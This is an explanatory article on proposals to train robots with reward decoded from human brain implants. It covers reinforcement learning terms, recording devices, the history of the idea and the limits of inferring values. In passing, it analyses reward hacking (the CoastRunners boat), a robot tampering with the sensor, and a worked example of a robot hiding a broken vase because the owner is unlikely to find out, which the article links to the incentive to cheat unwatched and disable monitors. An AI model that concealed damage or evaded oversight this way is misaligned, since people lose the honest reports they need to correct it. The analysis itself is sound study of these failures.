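# Reading human reward signals through brain implants to train robots

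## The proposal and the terms it uses

Training robots on human reward signals is a proposal in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial systems do what people want. Sensors implanted in people's brains would pick up the activity that registers whether the last moment was good or bad. A computer would combine the readings from many people into one number, and robots would learn by trial and error to increase it. Usually a programmer decides what counts as success for a robot and writes the rule in code. Under the proposal, the code would only tell the robot to maximise a measurement taken from people.

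Nobody has built such a system, and its parts are at very different stages of development. In 2012 two paralysed people steered robot arms through electrodes in their brains, and engineers routinely train robots by reward. It is much harder to measure reliably how good a moment was for the person who lived through it, or to find a rule for adding one person's reading to another's.

### A cup of tea, link by link

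The proposal is a chain with five links: an implant, a decoder, a transmission, a combined measure and a robot that learns. Suppose that Anna comes home tired at four in the afternoon. Her household robot boils the kettle, makes tea and hands her the cup. She shares the house with three other adults, one of them a nurse who works nights and is asleep upstairs. All four have implants. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

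As Anna drinks, groups of neurons in her brain fire faster or slower, and fine metal contacts nearby pick up the changes in voltage. At this point the recordings are only voltage traces, with no part labeled as pleasant.

The decoder is a program that turns the traces into an estimate of reward. To calibrate it, its builders first record Anna's brain during events whose value to her they know or can ask her about, such as a small prize, a loss or a sip of juice. They then adjust the program until its output matches those values. Alignment researchers call this step grounding. The decoder can be no more accurate than the values used to calibrate it. If Anna overstated her enjoyment to be polite, the builders will have built that error into the program. On a scale where 0 is an ordinary moment and 1 is the best moment of the calibration session, the decoder puts the tea at 0.8.

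The implant then sends the 0.8 by radio to a receiver outside the skull, which passes it to a network. This link should worry engineers least. Scientific American reported that in 2002 Kevin Warwick, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Reading, had electrodes put into the nerves of his left forearm and used them to control a robot hand, a wheelchair and the lights in his laboratory. In Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick*, he recalled going to Columbia University in New York, connecting his nervous system to the internet and moving the hand in Reading in real time, while sensors in its fingertips sent back pulses that he could feel. His implant was in his arm and carried movement commands, so the experiment is evidence about sending nerve signals, not about reading reward.

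Next, a computer combines the four housemates' numbers, most simply by averaging them. Anna's 0.8 and three zeros average to 0.2. A few minutes earlier, the kettle's whistle woke the nurse, whose decoder gave −0.4, which made the average −0.1. The computer broadcasts each new value to every robot on the network. It could instead use a sum, which would treat a crowded house differently from an empty one, or a rule that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off, which would make the whistle count for more than the tea.

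The robot receives −0.1 and later 0.2, with no label showing whose brain signals produced these numbers or why. Over many afternoons, its learning algorithm must work out which of the robot's actions came before good numbers and which came before bad ones. If training succeeds, the robot learns to make tea for Anna in a pan.

### Reward, return and value

The last step uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by acting and receiving reward. The *state* is the information about the situation that the robot can use to choose what to do, such as that Anna is on the sofa, it is four o'clock and the kettle is empty. An *action* is what the robot does next. A *policy* is the rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. After every action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number.

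A learner that cared only for the next reward would never boil a kettle, since the boiling brings a whistle and the tea comes later. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with later ones shrunk:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after the one that follows, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In the tea example, the robot gets −0.1 for boiling the water, 0 for pouring and 0.2 for handing over the cup. With γ at 0.9, the return is −0.1 + 0 + 0.81 × 0.2, or 0.062. Standing still returns 0, so the robot does better to make tea. If γ is 0.7, the return from making tea drops to −0.1 + 0 + 0.49 × 0.2, or −0.002, and standing still becomes the better choice. Anna's brain signal doesn't determine γ, so an engineer still has to choose it by hand, even though the scheme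 is meant to replace hand-written rewards.

The robot cannot know the return in advance, so it keeps an estimate for each state, the *learned value*. It corrects the estimate by the *prediction error*:

prediction error = reward just received + γ × value of the new state − value of the old state

Suppose the robot is standing in front of Anna with the cup, and its learned value for that state is 0.15. It hands over the tea and receives a reward of 0.2, and no further reward follows. The prediction error is 0.05, so the result was slightly better than expected, and the robot raises its estimate. After enough cups, the estimate reaches 0.2 and the prediction error falls to zero, although the tea is just as good.

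Neuroscientists use the same terms for brains. According to *Human preferences as RL critic values*, an essay that compares the two fields, the signal in dopamine (a chemical messenger between neurons) that neuroscientists call a reward prediction error is the same quantity as the one in the mathematics. Most of the good experimental evidence comes from animals and from predictions over short spans. If the equation holds in people, an implant that recorded prediction errors would register less and less from Anna's daily cup of tea, even while she went on enjoying it. Reward, learned value and prediction error are different quantities, and the short form of the proposal does not specify which one the implant should read.

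In an online discussion of machine intelligence, Tim Tyler (2009) wanted to define reinforcement-learning systems as systems that learn from one or more scalar reward signals (a scalar is a single number). By that definition, he considered human brains to be huge reinforcement-learning systems. He was disagreeing with the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who held that humans are not systems of this kind. The proposal depends on something close to Tyler's view. Reward need not be all there is to a mind, but some signal in the head must do what the reward number does in the equations. Tyler's definition also allows for several reward signals. If a brain uses several at once, the decoder's builders must decide how to weigh them against each other before anyone can decide how to weigh Anna against the nurse.

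### From written rules to learned ones

A *reward function* is the rule that assigns reward to situations or events. A programmer writing one by hand might give the robot one point whenever a full cup is within Anna's reach. Roboticists have already replaced some of this code with human feedback. In O'Reilly's *Brad Knox on creating a strong illusion of life*, Knox described an experiment in which a person who knew nothing of computer science pressed buttons to reward or punish the robot, in place of an expert's code. He asked how the learning algorithm had to change to learn what that person was teaching. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, people rate answers or choose between them. Developers then fit a model to these judgements and train the chatbot on the reward that the model predicts.

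An implant would replace the button a person presses to reward the robot. It would save effort and give a reading at every moment instead of a few, but the person would no longer decide what deserves reward. With a button, Anna can enjoy a cigarette and still choose not to reward the robot that brought it.

*Value learning* is the broader term for having a machine learn what people value instead of programming it in. Kaj Sotala's *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* points out that the field still lacks a satisfactory definition of human values, and argues that the usual candidate, preference, is inadequate. It proposes defining them as mental representations that encode the brain's value function, in the reinforcement learning sense. The implant proposal is similar, but it reads a reward signal, which reflects the reward just received, whereas a value function estimates the reward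 to expect from a situation. A person who dreads the dentist and goes anyway gets a poor reward in the chair, but may well place a high value on having gone.

### Ways of recording from a brain

The Royal Society's *iHuman* defines neural interfaces broadly as devices that interact with a person's nervous system. A brain–computer interface is a neural interface that records brain activity and passes it to a computer. Some also send current into the brain. The proposal needs only recording, but a device that does both might be able to produce reward directly, without the experience that would normally cause it.

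The main kinds of brain-recording device differ in where the sensor sits. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp. It needs no surgery, but skin, fat and skull lie between the electrode and the brain, and no scalp electrode can pick out a single neuron. Other devices outside the head measure magnetic fields or shine near-infrared light through the skull to track blood flow, and they can't pick out single neurons either. Electrocorticography (ECoG) puts the electrodes under the skull, on the surface of the brain. Its resolution is a few millimetres at best, and a patch that size holds a great many neurons. Recording from individual neurons requires a depth electrode, which is a thin wire or needle inserted into the brain tissue.

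Recording devices differ in how finely they record and how much of the brain they cover. Even a probe that followed 100,000 neurons in one cubic millimetre would miss nearly all of the brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which needs a scanner the size of a small room, covers the whole brain, but at a resolution of only about a millimetre and about a second, according to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, the organisers' account of a meeting on brain technology and AI. Surgeons cannot simply add needles until they cover the whole brain, the account explains, because each needle damages cells on its way in. The ratio of damaged to recorded cells, known in the field as the "butcher number", is far too high for whole-brain recording.

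Scalp sensors and implanted electrodes both have drawbacks for the proposal, because several of the structures that neuroscientists connect with emotional reactions, including the amygdala, lie deep in the brain. Scalp sensors work worst at that depth, and electrodes do the most damage on the way there. Some newer devices avoid opening the skull. The company Synchron threads an electrode array through the jugular vein to a blood vessel in the brain, and patients have used it to operate a computer. However, the array can only go where blood vessels allow.

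The first steps, recording brain signals and decoding them, already work for movement. The Swiss institute NeuroRestore has built what it calls a digital bridge for people with spinal cord injuries. As Gresham College describes it, ECoG signals from the part of the cortex that governs movement go to a processing unit, which predicts the movement the patient intends. With such a system, a man whose legs had been paralysed for twelve years stood up and walked with a walker. A reward decoder would have the same layout but would be much harder to check. An engineer can test a movement decoder by asking the patient to lift the left foot and watching whether it rises, but there is no comparable visible result that shows how much the patient values a cup of tea.

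### Three designs

"Training machines on brain signals" can mean any of three designs, and an objection that rules out one may not rule out another.

In the first design, which is the proposal in its pure form, the signal is the robot's objective. The robot receives the combined measure in real time, and its return is the discounted sum of those values. Everyone who is to count must wear a working implant for as long as the robots run. The robots have no goal beyond this measure, so if one finds a way to raise it that does Anna no good, its objective doesn't penalize using it.

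In the second design, the signal is training data for a reward model. Researchers record the signal from a limited group of volunteers for a limited time, along with what is happening around them, and fit a model that predicts the signal from the situation. The robot then learns from the predictions. This is RLHF with brain recordings in place of ratings. Once the model is trained, the volunteers can have their implants removed, and there is no live sensor for the robot to interfere with. However, the model has to extrapolate to situations the recordings don't cover. If the volunteers drank tea only in the afternoon, its prediction for tea at three in the morning may be badly off, and the robot will still act on it.

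The third design treats the signal as evidence about what people want. The robot aims to give Anna what she wants without knowing what that is, and it uses brain readings as clues alongside her words and habits. Suppose it gives even odds to two hypotheses: Anna wants tea in the afternoon, or she wants to be left alone but is glad of anything warm. Suppose a reading of at least 0.8 would occur 60 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and 20 per cent under the second. After such a reading, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first hypothesis from one half to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 75 per cent. If the robot then learns that the decoder has been faulty all week and gives high readings whatever happens, the reading is equally likely under both hypotheses, and the probability stays at one half. A robot of the first design would have accepted the faulty 0.8 as accurate. The third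 design's weakness is that the 60 and 20 per cent figures depend on a model of how wants give rise to brain signals. Somebody has to supply that model, which is a large part of what value learning was supposed to find out.

### Where the idea comes from

No known early text brings together implants, a broadcast and a combined measure. The parts come from several sources, and the oldest part is the measuring instrument.

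In 1881 the economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth imagined a perfect device, the "hedonimeter", that would register a person's pleasure from moment to moment and trace it as a curve. The area under the curve between two dates would be the quantity of happiness in that period. To get from one person to everybody, Edgeworth added up the areas:

total happiness = Σᵢ ∫ hᵢ(t) dt

where hᵢ(t) is the height of person i's curve at time t. He took it as an axiom that the smallest pleasure anyone can notice has the same value, whoever feels it and whenever. To the objection that we know our own pleasures directly and can only infer other people's, he replied that a larger number of measurements can make up for a poorer instrument. That helps if the errors are random. It does nothing for a decoder that reads every tired person too high.

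*Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes this as a scientific project, in which Edgeworth wanted to make utilitarianism exact by grounding it in evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on stimulus. He gave each individual a mathematical function that included the individual's capacity for pleasure. He had therefore described the measuring device, the combined measure and the goal of maximising it in the nineteenth century. He had no machine to do the maximising, and his instrument was meant to record pleasure as the person consciously judged it, whereas an implant would record the activity of neurons.

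The idea of machines that learn from human happiness long predates any link to implants. Bill Hibbard's slides *What is This Thing Called Love?* describe machines that read happiness from faces, voices and body language. In 2021 Robert Long, writing on the forum LessWrong, set out what brain–computer interfaces might do for alignment. He listed three possible uses, crediting the division to an unpublished draft by Borg and Sandberg: enhancing human intelligence, merging humans with AI, and helping people align AI systems that remain separate. Long wrote about the third, for which recording brain activity is enough. He thought that brain data could give a model more to learn from than typed answers do, and could turn a plain yes or no into a fuller signal of approval. He found that value learning was the use people brought up most often in conversation, and the one about which it was hardest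 to say anything definite. He left open whether a brain signal would be much better than asking people to rate things from 1 to 10, which is still a fair question to ask about all three designs.

In January 2023, 16 researchers and specialists met for two hours to list ways in which neurotechnology might serve alignment. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* reports six clusters of ideas from the meeting, the last of which is "BCIs creating a reward signal" (a BCI is a brain–computer interface). One version of this idea would use cheap devices to measure well-being on the scale of humanity and build the results into the design and training of AI systems, not necessarily in real time. This is closest to the second design. The other version matches the first design and would use human cognition as the live reward for a reinforcement-learning agent, which could test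 people's responses to actions it had not yet taken.

The participants also ranked the clusters, and they rated the ones they thought would help alignment most as the least feasible and slowest to develop. These rankings are weak evidence because they reflect a small group's impressions from one afternoon. Nobody joined the breakout room on cost, so the organisers quickly filled in that ranking themselves.

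The idea has since appeared closer to mainstream reinforcement learning. A passage from the essay "The Era of Experience", quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, lists measurable quantities from which future agents could draw their reward, including pleasure and pain as well as profit, exam results and energy consumption. The passage also suggests that one could in principle build a separate agent to optimise each.

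## The argument for reading reward instead of writing it

The case for the implants rests on four claims:

1. A programmer who writes a reward function by hand leaves out things that people care about, and a machine that is good at maximising reward will exploit the omissions.
2. The human brain already evaluates events of every kind, including those no programmer thought of.
3. Sensors can read that evaluation with less distortion than anyone gets from watching what people do or asking them what they want.
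4. A machine that maximises the reading will therefore serve people.

Few programmers would think to write a rule against letting a kettle whistle while a night nurse is asleep upstairs. Her brain registered the whistle anyway, and the robot received a reward of −0.1. If all four claims hold, nobody has to list everything that matters to people, because whatever bothers them lowers the reward.

The brain may produce several evaluations, and a high reading may not mean that the person has been well served. A robot might raise the reading by acting on the sensor instead of the world. Butlin also notes in *AI Alignment and Human Reward* that people value things in different ways, so somebody has to choose which of these an AI should follow. But whether an implant has any advantage over the methods engineers already use depends mostly on the claims about hand-written rewards and distortion.

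### What programmers leave out

OpenAI described a learning program that never finished the race in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, because it had found a bug that let it run up a high score by crashing round in circles. Armstrong and Mindermann cite the case in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) as an example of a simple reward that doesn't match what the operator wanted.

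The game's makers wrote the score for human players, who already know that the point of a race is to finish it. So the case is good evidence that a learner will exploit a gap between a score and its purpose, but weaker evidence that careful designers can't close such gaps. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem with measures that researchers built to judge machines, such as standard scores for translations and computer-generated images, which give degenerate results when a program optimises them directly. They write that part of the difficulty is that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want from a task.

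Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, agrees that good reward functions are hard to write, but complains that researchers who say so seldom write one that is as correct as humanly possible. He imagines a company whose automated customer service maximises profit. The system learns to treat a regulator's fines as a cost like any other, and it gives expensive help only to customers who are likely to complain. The company could multiply every fine by 100 in the reward function, but that works properly only if all mistreated customers are equally likely to complain. Holtman thinks a penalty that measures the mistreatment itself would be safer. The difference between harm and reported harm is also a problem for brain readings.

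### Rewards that nobody writes as code

Even if Holtman is too hopeful about hand-written rewards, implants are not the only alternative. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF emerged for domains where a reward function is hard to design. Leike and colleagues call the general method reward modelling. It assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it.

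According to outside accounts, companies use a mixture of methods to set rewards for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which covers preference data for current models, says developers use preferences "when there is no right answer", for example when they ask which of two poems is better. Where there is a right answer, as in arithmetic, a program can check it. A commenter on *We need a field of reward function design* describes another method, in which the developer writes a specification or a constitution, such as Anthropic's, and a second language model interprets it to produce the training signal. This is a reader's description, not a laboratory's, so it can't establish what any particular company does.

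Developers still have to write principles by hand, but they don't need to list every case. They can write "be considerate of others in the house" and rely on the judging model to apply the rule to using the kettle while a nurse is asleep. The model may misapply the rule or fail to detect the nurse, but the faults of hand-written code still don't justify choosing an implant over a judging model or ratings. An implant would be preferable only if it measured what people want more accurately.

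### Working back from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, without asking anyone questions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Ng and Russell's 2000 proposal to pick the reward function under which an expert's total reward exceeds that of every alternative policy by a margin. Engineers have since used rewards inferred from expert driving to guide self-driving cars in unfamiliar surroundings.

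People aren't experts at everything they do, so later versions allow for mistakes. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which means that people choose better actions more often but not always:

probability of an action ∝ exp(value of the action)

Suppose Anna is trying to give up biscuits. Leaving the tin shut is worth 1 to her and opening it is worth 0, so the formula predicts that she will open it on 27 per cent of afternoons. She opens it five afternoons in a row. Under the formula, the probability of that is about 0.14 per cent with her actual values and about 21 per cent with the values reversed. An algorithm that began with even odds would now put them at 148 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer, and every further biscuit would raise them, because the formula allows only for random mistakes and Anna makes the same one every day.

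This kind of error is a serious problem for any robot that is supposed to pursue a person's goals. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that it matters less for a robot that only has to imitate the person. Impatience causes a related difficulty. Many people prefer the larger, later reward when both are far off but switch to the smaller one when it comes within reach, a pattern known as hyperbolic discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that algorithms that watch such an agent can't infer enough about its reward to identify the best policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds the more practical objection that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

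Armstrong and Mindermann prove something more general. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, the procedure that turns wants into actions, with all its biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy π that results:

p(R) = π

The observer sees only Anna's behavior and has to infer both what she wants and how she chooses. She may want biscuits and be good at getting what she wants. She may want to be healthy but give in to temptation, or want nothing and open the tin out of habit. She might even hate biscuits and always choose whatever she hates most. All four descriptions predict the same behavior on the five afternoons.

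Anna's behaviour can't rule out any reward function. For each reward function, we can define a planner that produces her actual behaviour no matter which reward it is given, so the two together fit everything she does. The practical harm may be large, because for any policy the robot adopts, some reward function that fits the observations makes its loss at least half the worst loss any policy could have.

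Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The planner that ignores reward, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, is about as simple as any explanation can be. Flipping the sign of the reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given adds only two minus signs to the program. A preference for simplicity therefore cannot separate a reasonable account of Anna's wants from its exact reverse. These results hold for any computer language in which a few basic operations are short to write. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with supporting arguments but no proof, that the account people would accept is more complicated than the absurd ones.

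Yet people work out each other's wants all the time, and often agree about who is being irrational. The paper attributes this to shared *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a lapse, which people did not get from observation alone. A machine would need some of these assumptions too.

### Whether brain data would settle it

The theorem already assumes the observer can perfectly predict everything Anna will do, so a recording that only improved those predictions would add nothing. An implant could instead help by showing how her brain arrives at her actions. But in an essay on LessWrong, Armstrong argues that the ambiguity remains even for someone who has observed a person's "internal brain wiring".

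His example is a very simple agent with two buttons. It presses the left one until an outsider flips a switch, then presses the right one until the outsider flips the switch again, and so on. We know the agent's whole program, but the program doesn't determine what the agent wants. It may want the left button pressed, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may want the right button pressed, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button gives it pleasure.

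Some commenters thought the problem was exaggerated. One argued that natural assumptions and a few obvious observations, such as that he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, would rule out most of the absurd reward functions. Armstrong replied that a great many would survive, and that adding enough examples to eliminate them amounts to writing the reward function by hand.

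The commenters' argument is stronger for brains than for Armstrong's agent, which has no part that resembles a reward signal. If researchers find activity in Anna's brain that rises with a treat, falls with a burn and drives what she learns, then neither a planner that ignores reward nor one that seeks out whatever it finds worst describes her well. An implant could therefore narrow the plausible descriptions of her a good deal, provided that its builders assume this activity represents what she wants. But the electrode recordings can't confirm that assumption. Anna's brain probably does register the biscuit as a treat, but measuring her enjoyment more precisely doesn't settle whether that enjoyment or her resolution should guide the robot.

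### What a reading adds to words

RLHF also relies on an implicit model of the person. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that designers must assume a model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model can lead to a poor estimate of the underlying reward. The remedy they test in human studies is to influence people to express preferences the way the algorithm expects.

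Researchers who favour brain feedback hope to avoid some of this. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) point out that designing a reward for each task is laborious and that most RLHF methods depend on explicit feedback. Sinapov and his co-workers at Tufts University object that existing methods often make people teach through unnatural expressions or gestures, and propose using the brain's own reward system instead. Both groups have a point about effort, since people can't keep giving frequent explicit feedback all day.

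It is harder to judge whether an implant would be more accurate. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's answers about their own values changed with the order of the questions, and another study in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. An implant would avoid distortions from putting a reaction into words, such as politeness. But if an irrelevant number changes how attractive a product seems to someone, even a perfect sensor will record the biased reaction. The decoder will also reproduce errors in any reports used to calibrate it.

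The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger has asked how much meaningful data a person with a brain–computer interface produces in thirty minutes compared with someone typing at a keyboard. He thought an experiment or careful estimate could probably answer this. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the decoder. At 40 words a minute, a typist produces about 7,000 characters in half an hour, or 7,000 bits at roughly one bit per character, a common estimate for English. A decoder that labels each second good or bad with 70 per cent accuracy would yield about 0.12 bits per reading, or some 210 bits in half an hour. A perfect decoder that distinguished ten levels every second would yield about 6,000 bits, still fewer than the typist.

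The raw recording contains far more than this, but the proposal reduces it to a single number before the robot receives anything. The implant compares better with a rating from 1 to 10 once a minute, which gives at most 100 bits. Some bits are also more useful than others. Most of what people type is unrelated to how much they enjoyed their tea, while a crude signal that arrives just as the robot acts may be very useful for training.

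In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav doubts that speed matters much. A person can probably do by typing anything she can do for an AI system through an implant, such as giving feedback or checking its plans. If the implant makes her twice as fast and the AI system then becomes twice as capable, the advantage is gone. This is a strong objection to using implants as a faster keyboard, but it doesn't address part of the present proposal, in which Anna doesn't operate anything and the robot learns from reactions she never chose to send. The remaining question is whether those reactions are a good guide.

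### The broken vase and the painful treatment

Anna reacts in the moment, and only to what she notices. One participant in a discussion of *Human preferences as RL critic values* was willing to say that the brain's value estimate reflects how good things seem to a person "at that moment in time", but still thought it surprisingly unhelpful for aligning AI. Two household examples show why that may be right. The numbers are again invented, and the examples leave out the other housemates.

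The robot knocks over Anna's vase while she is at work. If it tells her when she comes in, she is upset at once and the reading is −0.5. If it hides the pieces at the bottom of the bin, there is a 20 per cent chance that she finds them ten steps later, when the reading will be −0.8. With γ at 0.9, the expected return from hiding them is 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ × −0.8, or about −0.06, which is much better for the robot than −0.5. Hiding them would be better even if she were certain to find them, because the delay shrinks −0.8 to about −0.28.

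In the other case, Anna has a stiff shoulder that one painful session of stretching would cure. The session gives a reading of −0.6. Thirty days later she can lift her arm again, which is worth 0.3 a day from then on. If each day counts as one step and γ is 0.9, all those good days are worth only 0.13 today, too little to offset the −0.6, so the robot doesn't stretch her shoulder.

With γ at 0.99, the robot gives more weight to future reward and makes the right decision about Anna's shoulder. The good days are worth about 22, so it chooses the treatment by a wide margin. This result depends on the good readings continuing. If the implant records prediction errors, the signal soon fades because Anna comes to expect a working arm. If only the first good day registers, it is worth 0.22, and the robot again declines to treat her.

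Making the robot more patient doesn't solve the problem of the broken vase. At γ = 0.99 the robot owns up if discovery is certain, but at a 20 per cent chance it still hides the pieces, and it has good reason to hide them better. A learned value can stand in for a delayed benefit until the benefit reaches the sensor, but a loss that Anna never discovers doesn't reach the sensor at all. Holtman's customers who never complain are in the same position as Anna. Leike and colleagues list this problem, which they call *absent supervisor*, among the standard faults of badly specified objectives. The agent has an incentive to cheat when nobody is watching and to disable whatever monitors it.

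Other ways of setting the reward also fail on these cases, but at different points.

| Source of the reward | The hidden vase | The painful treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | The robot loses reward if the programmer thought of breakages and its sensors detect them | The robot gains reward if the programmer included the treatment |
| Observed behaviour | The robot learns honesty if the people it watches own up | The robot learns to treat if people keep their appointments |
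| Ratings | The robot loses reward if the rater sees what happened | The robot gains reward if the rater understands the purpose |
| Live brain readings | The robot loses nothing until somebody finds the pieces | The robot loses reward at once and may gain it later |

A supporter of implants can reply that Anna should watch footage of the day and the robot should learn from her reaction. This would help with the vase, as long as the robot doesn't choose the footage. But someone has to choose it and Anna has to watch it, which removes much of the saving in effort. Once she has seen the footage, she could also type that the robot broke her vase.

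The shoulder example is stronger evidence against the claim about distortion. Before the session starts, Anna can say that she knows it will hurt and wants it done. She is taking next month into account, which the reading during the stretch mostly doesn't reflect, so her words are a more accurate measure of what she wants.

### Measurement in place of negotiation

Another of Holtman's objections concerns why people find learned rewards attractive. Software projects, he writes, divide the work between a specification team and an implementation team. The specification team has to meet the people a system will affect, discover that their interests conflict, and look for terms they can accept. Many technologists would rather not do this, and a career in machine-learning research lets them avoid it. In the standard arrangement for teaching a reward function, a human teacher holds a remote control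 with one button for approval and one for punishment. This saves programming, but Holtman doesn't think the saving explains the enthusiasm for learned rewards. He attributes it to a hope that they will scale up until they automate away the difficult dealings with stakeholders.

He presents this as a belief, based partly on his experience with technical experts, and cites no survey to support it. Even if he is right about the motive, the method could still work. The best reply is that learning what people want is a separate question from deciding whose wants should count. Leike and colleagues explicitly set aside whose preferences an agent should follow and how to trade one user's against another's, and they claim that reward modelling is compatible with any answer. On this view, people would still have to negotiate, but a better instrument would give them better facts. It might even bring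 in people who are rarely heard now, such as a patient who cannot speak.

The reply works for Leike and colleagues because they restrict themselves to one agent and one user. The implant proposal can't be restricted this way, since it combines many people's readings by design. Its supporters could still agree that the people affected must negotiate the rule for combining them, which would meet much of the objection. But people who negotiate do more than report how they feel. Suppose that loud music in the afternoon gives Anna a reading of 0.9 and the sleeping nurse a reading of -0.7. With zeros from the other two housemates, the average is 0.05, so the robot plays the music every day. In a negotiation, the nurse could point out that the others promised her quiet afternoons when she moved in. That promise ought to count even when Anna's pleasure is stronger than the nurse's discomfort, but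 the implants would not register it as a reason.

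## Which brain signal would count as reward

The builders of the implants still have to choose which signal to read. The equations of reinforcement learning have one symbol for reward, but at least five different signals in a brain could claim the name. Suppose that Anna isn't expecting tea when the robot comes in with a tray. She has learned that the tray always means tea, and the tea is worth 1 to her. The five signals then change at different moments:

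| Candidate | What it measures | When the tray appears | When she drinks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | How good the event itself is for her, apart from anything it predicts | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction error | How much better or worse things turn out than she expected | 1 | 0 |
| Learned value | The total reward she expects from now on | 1 | 0 once the cup is empty |
| Pleasure | How much she enjoys the experience | Low | High if she is thirsty |
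| Wanting | How strongly the thing attracts her | High | Falls as she finishes |

A calibration session with small treats might not be enough to distinguish these five signals, since each is high at some point between when the tray arrives and the last sip. A robot that maximised one signal could still behave very differently from one that maximised another.

### Monkeys, a light and some juice

The best evidence, which comes from animals, is for the prediction error. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) compared recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys with a learning rule from computer science. These neurons lie in two neighbouring areas of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their fibres reach the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deep structure that helps select actions.

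In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever when a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got nothing, the neurons' firing fell below its normal rate when the juice would have come.

Neurons that registered primary reward would have kept firing at the juice. The prediction error, written δ (delta), fits the recordings better:

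δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the formula from the tea example in symbols, where r is the reward and V(s) and V(s′) are the learned values of the old and new states. If the juice is worth 1 and γ is 1, the light raises the monkey's expectation from 0 to 1, so δ is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. After that, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 if the juice arrives and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 if it doesn't.

Later recordings support this account but also show that dopamine neurons differ in how they respond. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the size of the response varies with the gap between the actual and expected reward. But in rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that only 13 of 44 neurons changed their firing significantly for unexpected rewards, and only 7 for omitted ones. *Dopamine error signal to actively cope with lack of expected reward* describes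 some dopamine neurons in rats that fired more, rather than less, when an expected reward failed to arrive. An electrode that picked up only a few neurons could therefore give a weak reading, or one with the wrong sign.

Dopamine may also be a poor signal of harm. In the monkeys, puffs of air to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth didn't produce the burst, and very few neurons responded to signals that something unpleasant was coming. Schultz and colleagues took this to mean that the system carries information about good events but not bad ones, though they thought some other system might treat a missing reward as a punishment. If people are similar, a dopamine sensor could miss the nurse's reaction to the kettle.

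The formula also needs r, the signal that matters most to the proposal, and it is much less clear where the brain computes it. Schultz and colleagues assume in their model that the midbrain receives information about reward from elsewhere and combines it with the change in expectation. Seth Herd, who wrote *Human preferences as RL critic values*, mentions curiosity and social approval as candidates for innate reward alongside things like food, but he knows of no hard evidence that these two are innate rather than learned.

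### When prediction errors are a safe target

Suppose the builders settle for prediction errors. Anna's reading then fades as she gets used to her daily tea, which seems to leave the robot with no reason to make it. But the robot maximises a sum over time, and in the sum most of the value terms cancel. Over two steps:

δ₁ + γδ₂ = [r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)]

= r₁ + γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − V(s₀)

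The term γV(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After n steps only the two ends are left:

δ₁ + γδ₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹δₙ = (r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ) + γⁿV(sₙ) − V(s₀)

The bracket on the right is the discounted sum of rewards. V(s₀) is the reward Anna expected when the robot started, and the robot's later actions can't change it. The final value term is zero if she expects no further reward at the end, and with γ below 1 it shrinks towards zero over a long run. So if Anna's values stay fixed, the policy that collects the most prediction error also collects the most reward.

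The robot must also use the same γ as Anna's brain. If the robot's γ is lower, part of each intermediate value doesn't cancel, and the robot gets extra reward for keeping her in states where she expects a lot of reward.

Without discounting, for simplicity, an unexpected drink worth 1 gives a total error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If a tray announces the drink, the error is 1 when the tray appears and 0 when the drink arrives, so the total is still 1. If Anna fully expected the drink from the start, the total is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Failing to bring it would give −1, so the robot still gains 1 by serving her. The robot gains nothing by bringing a tray without the drink, because the error is 1 and then −1.

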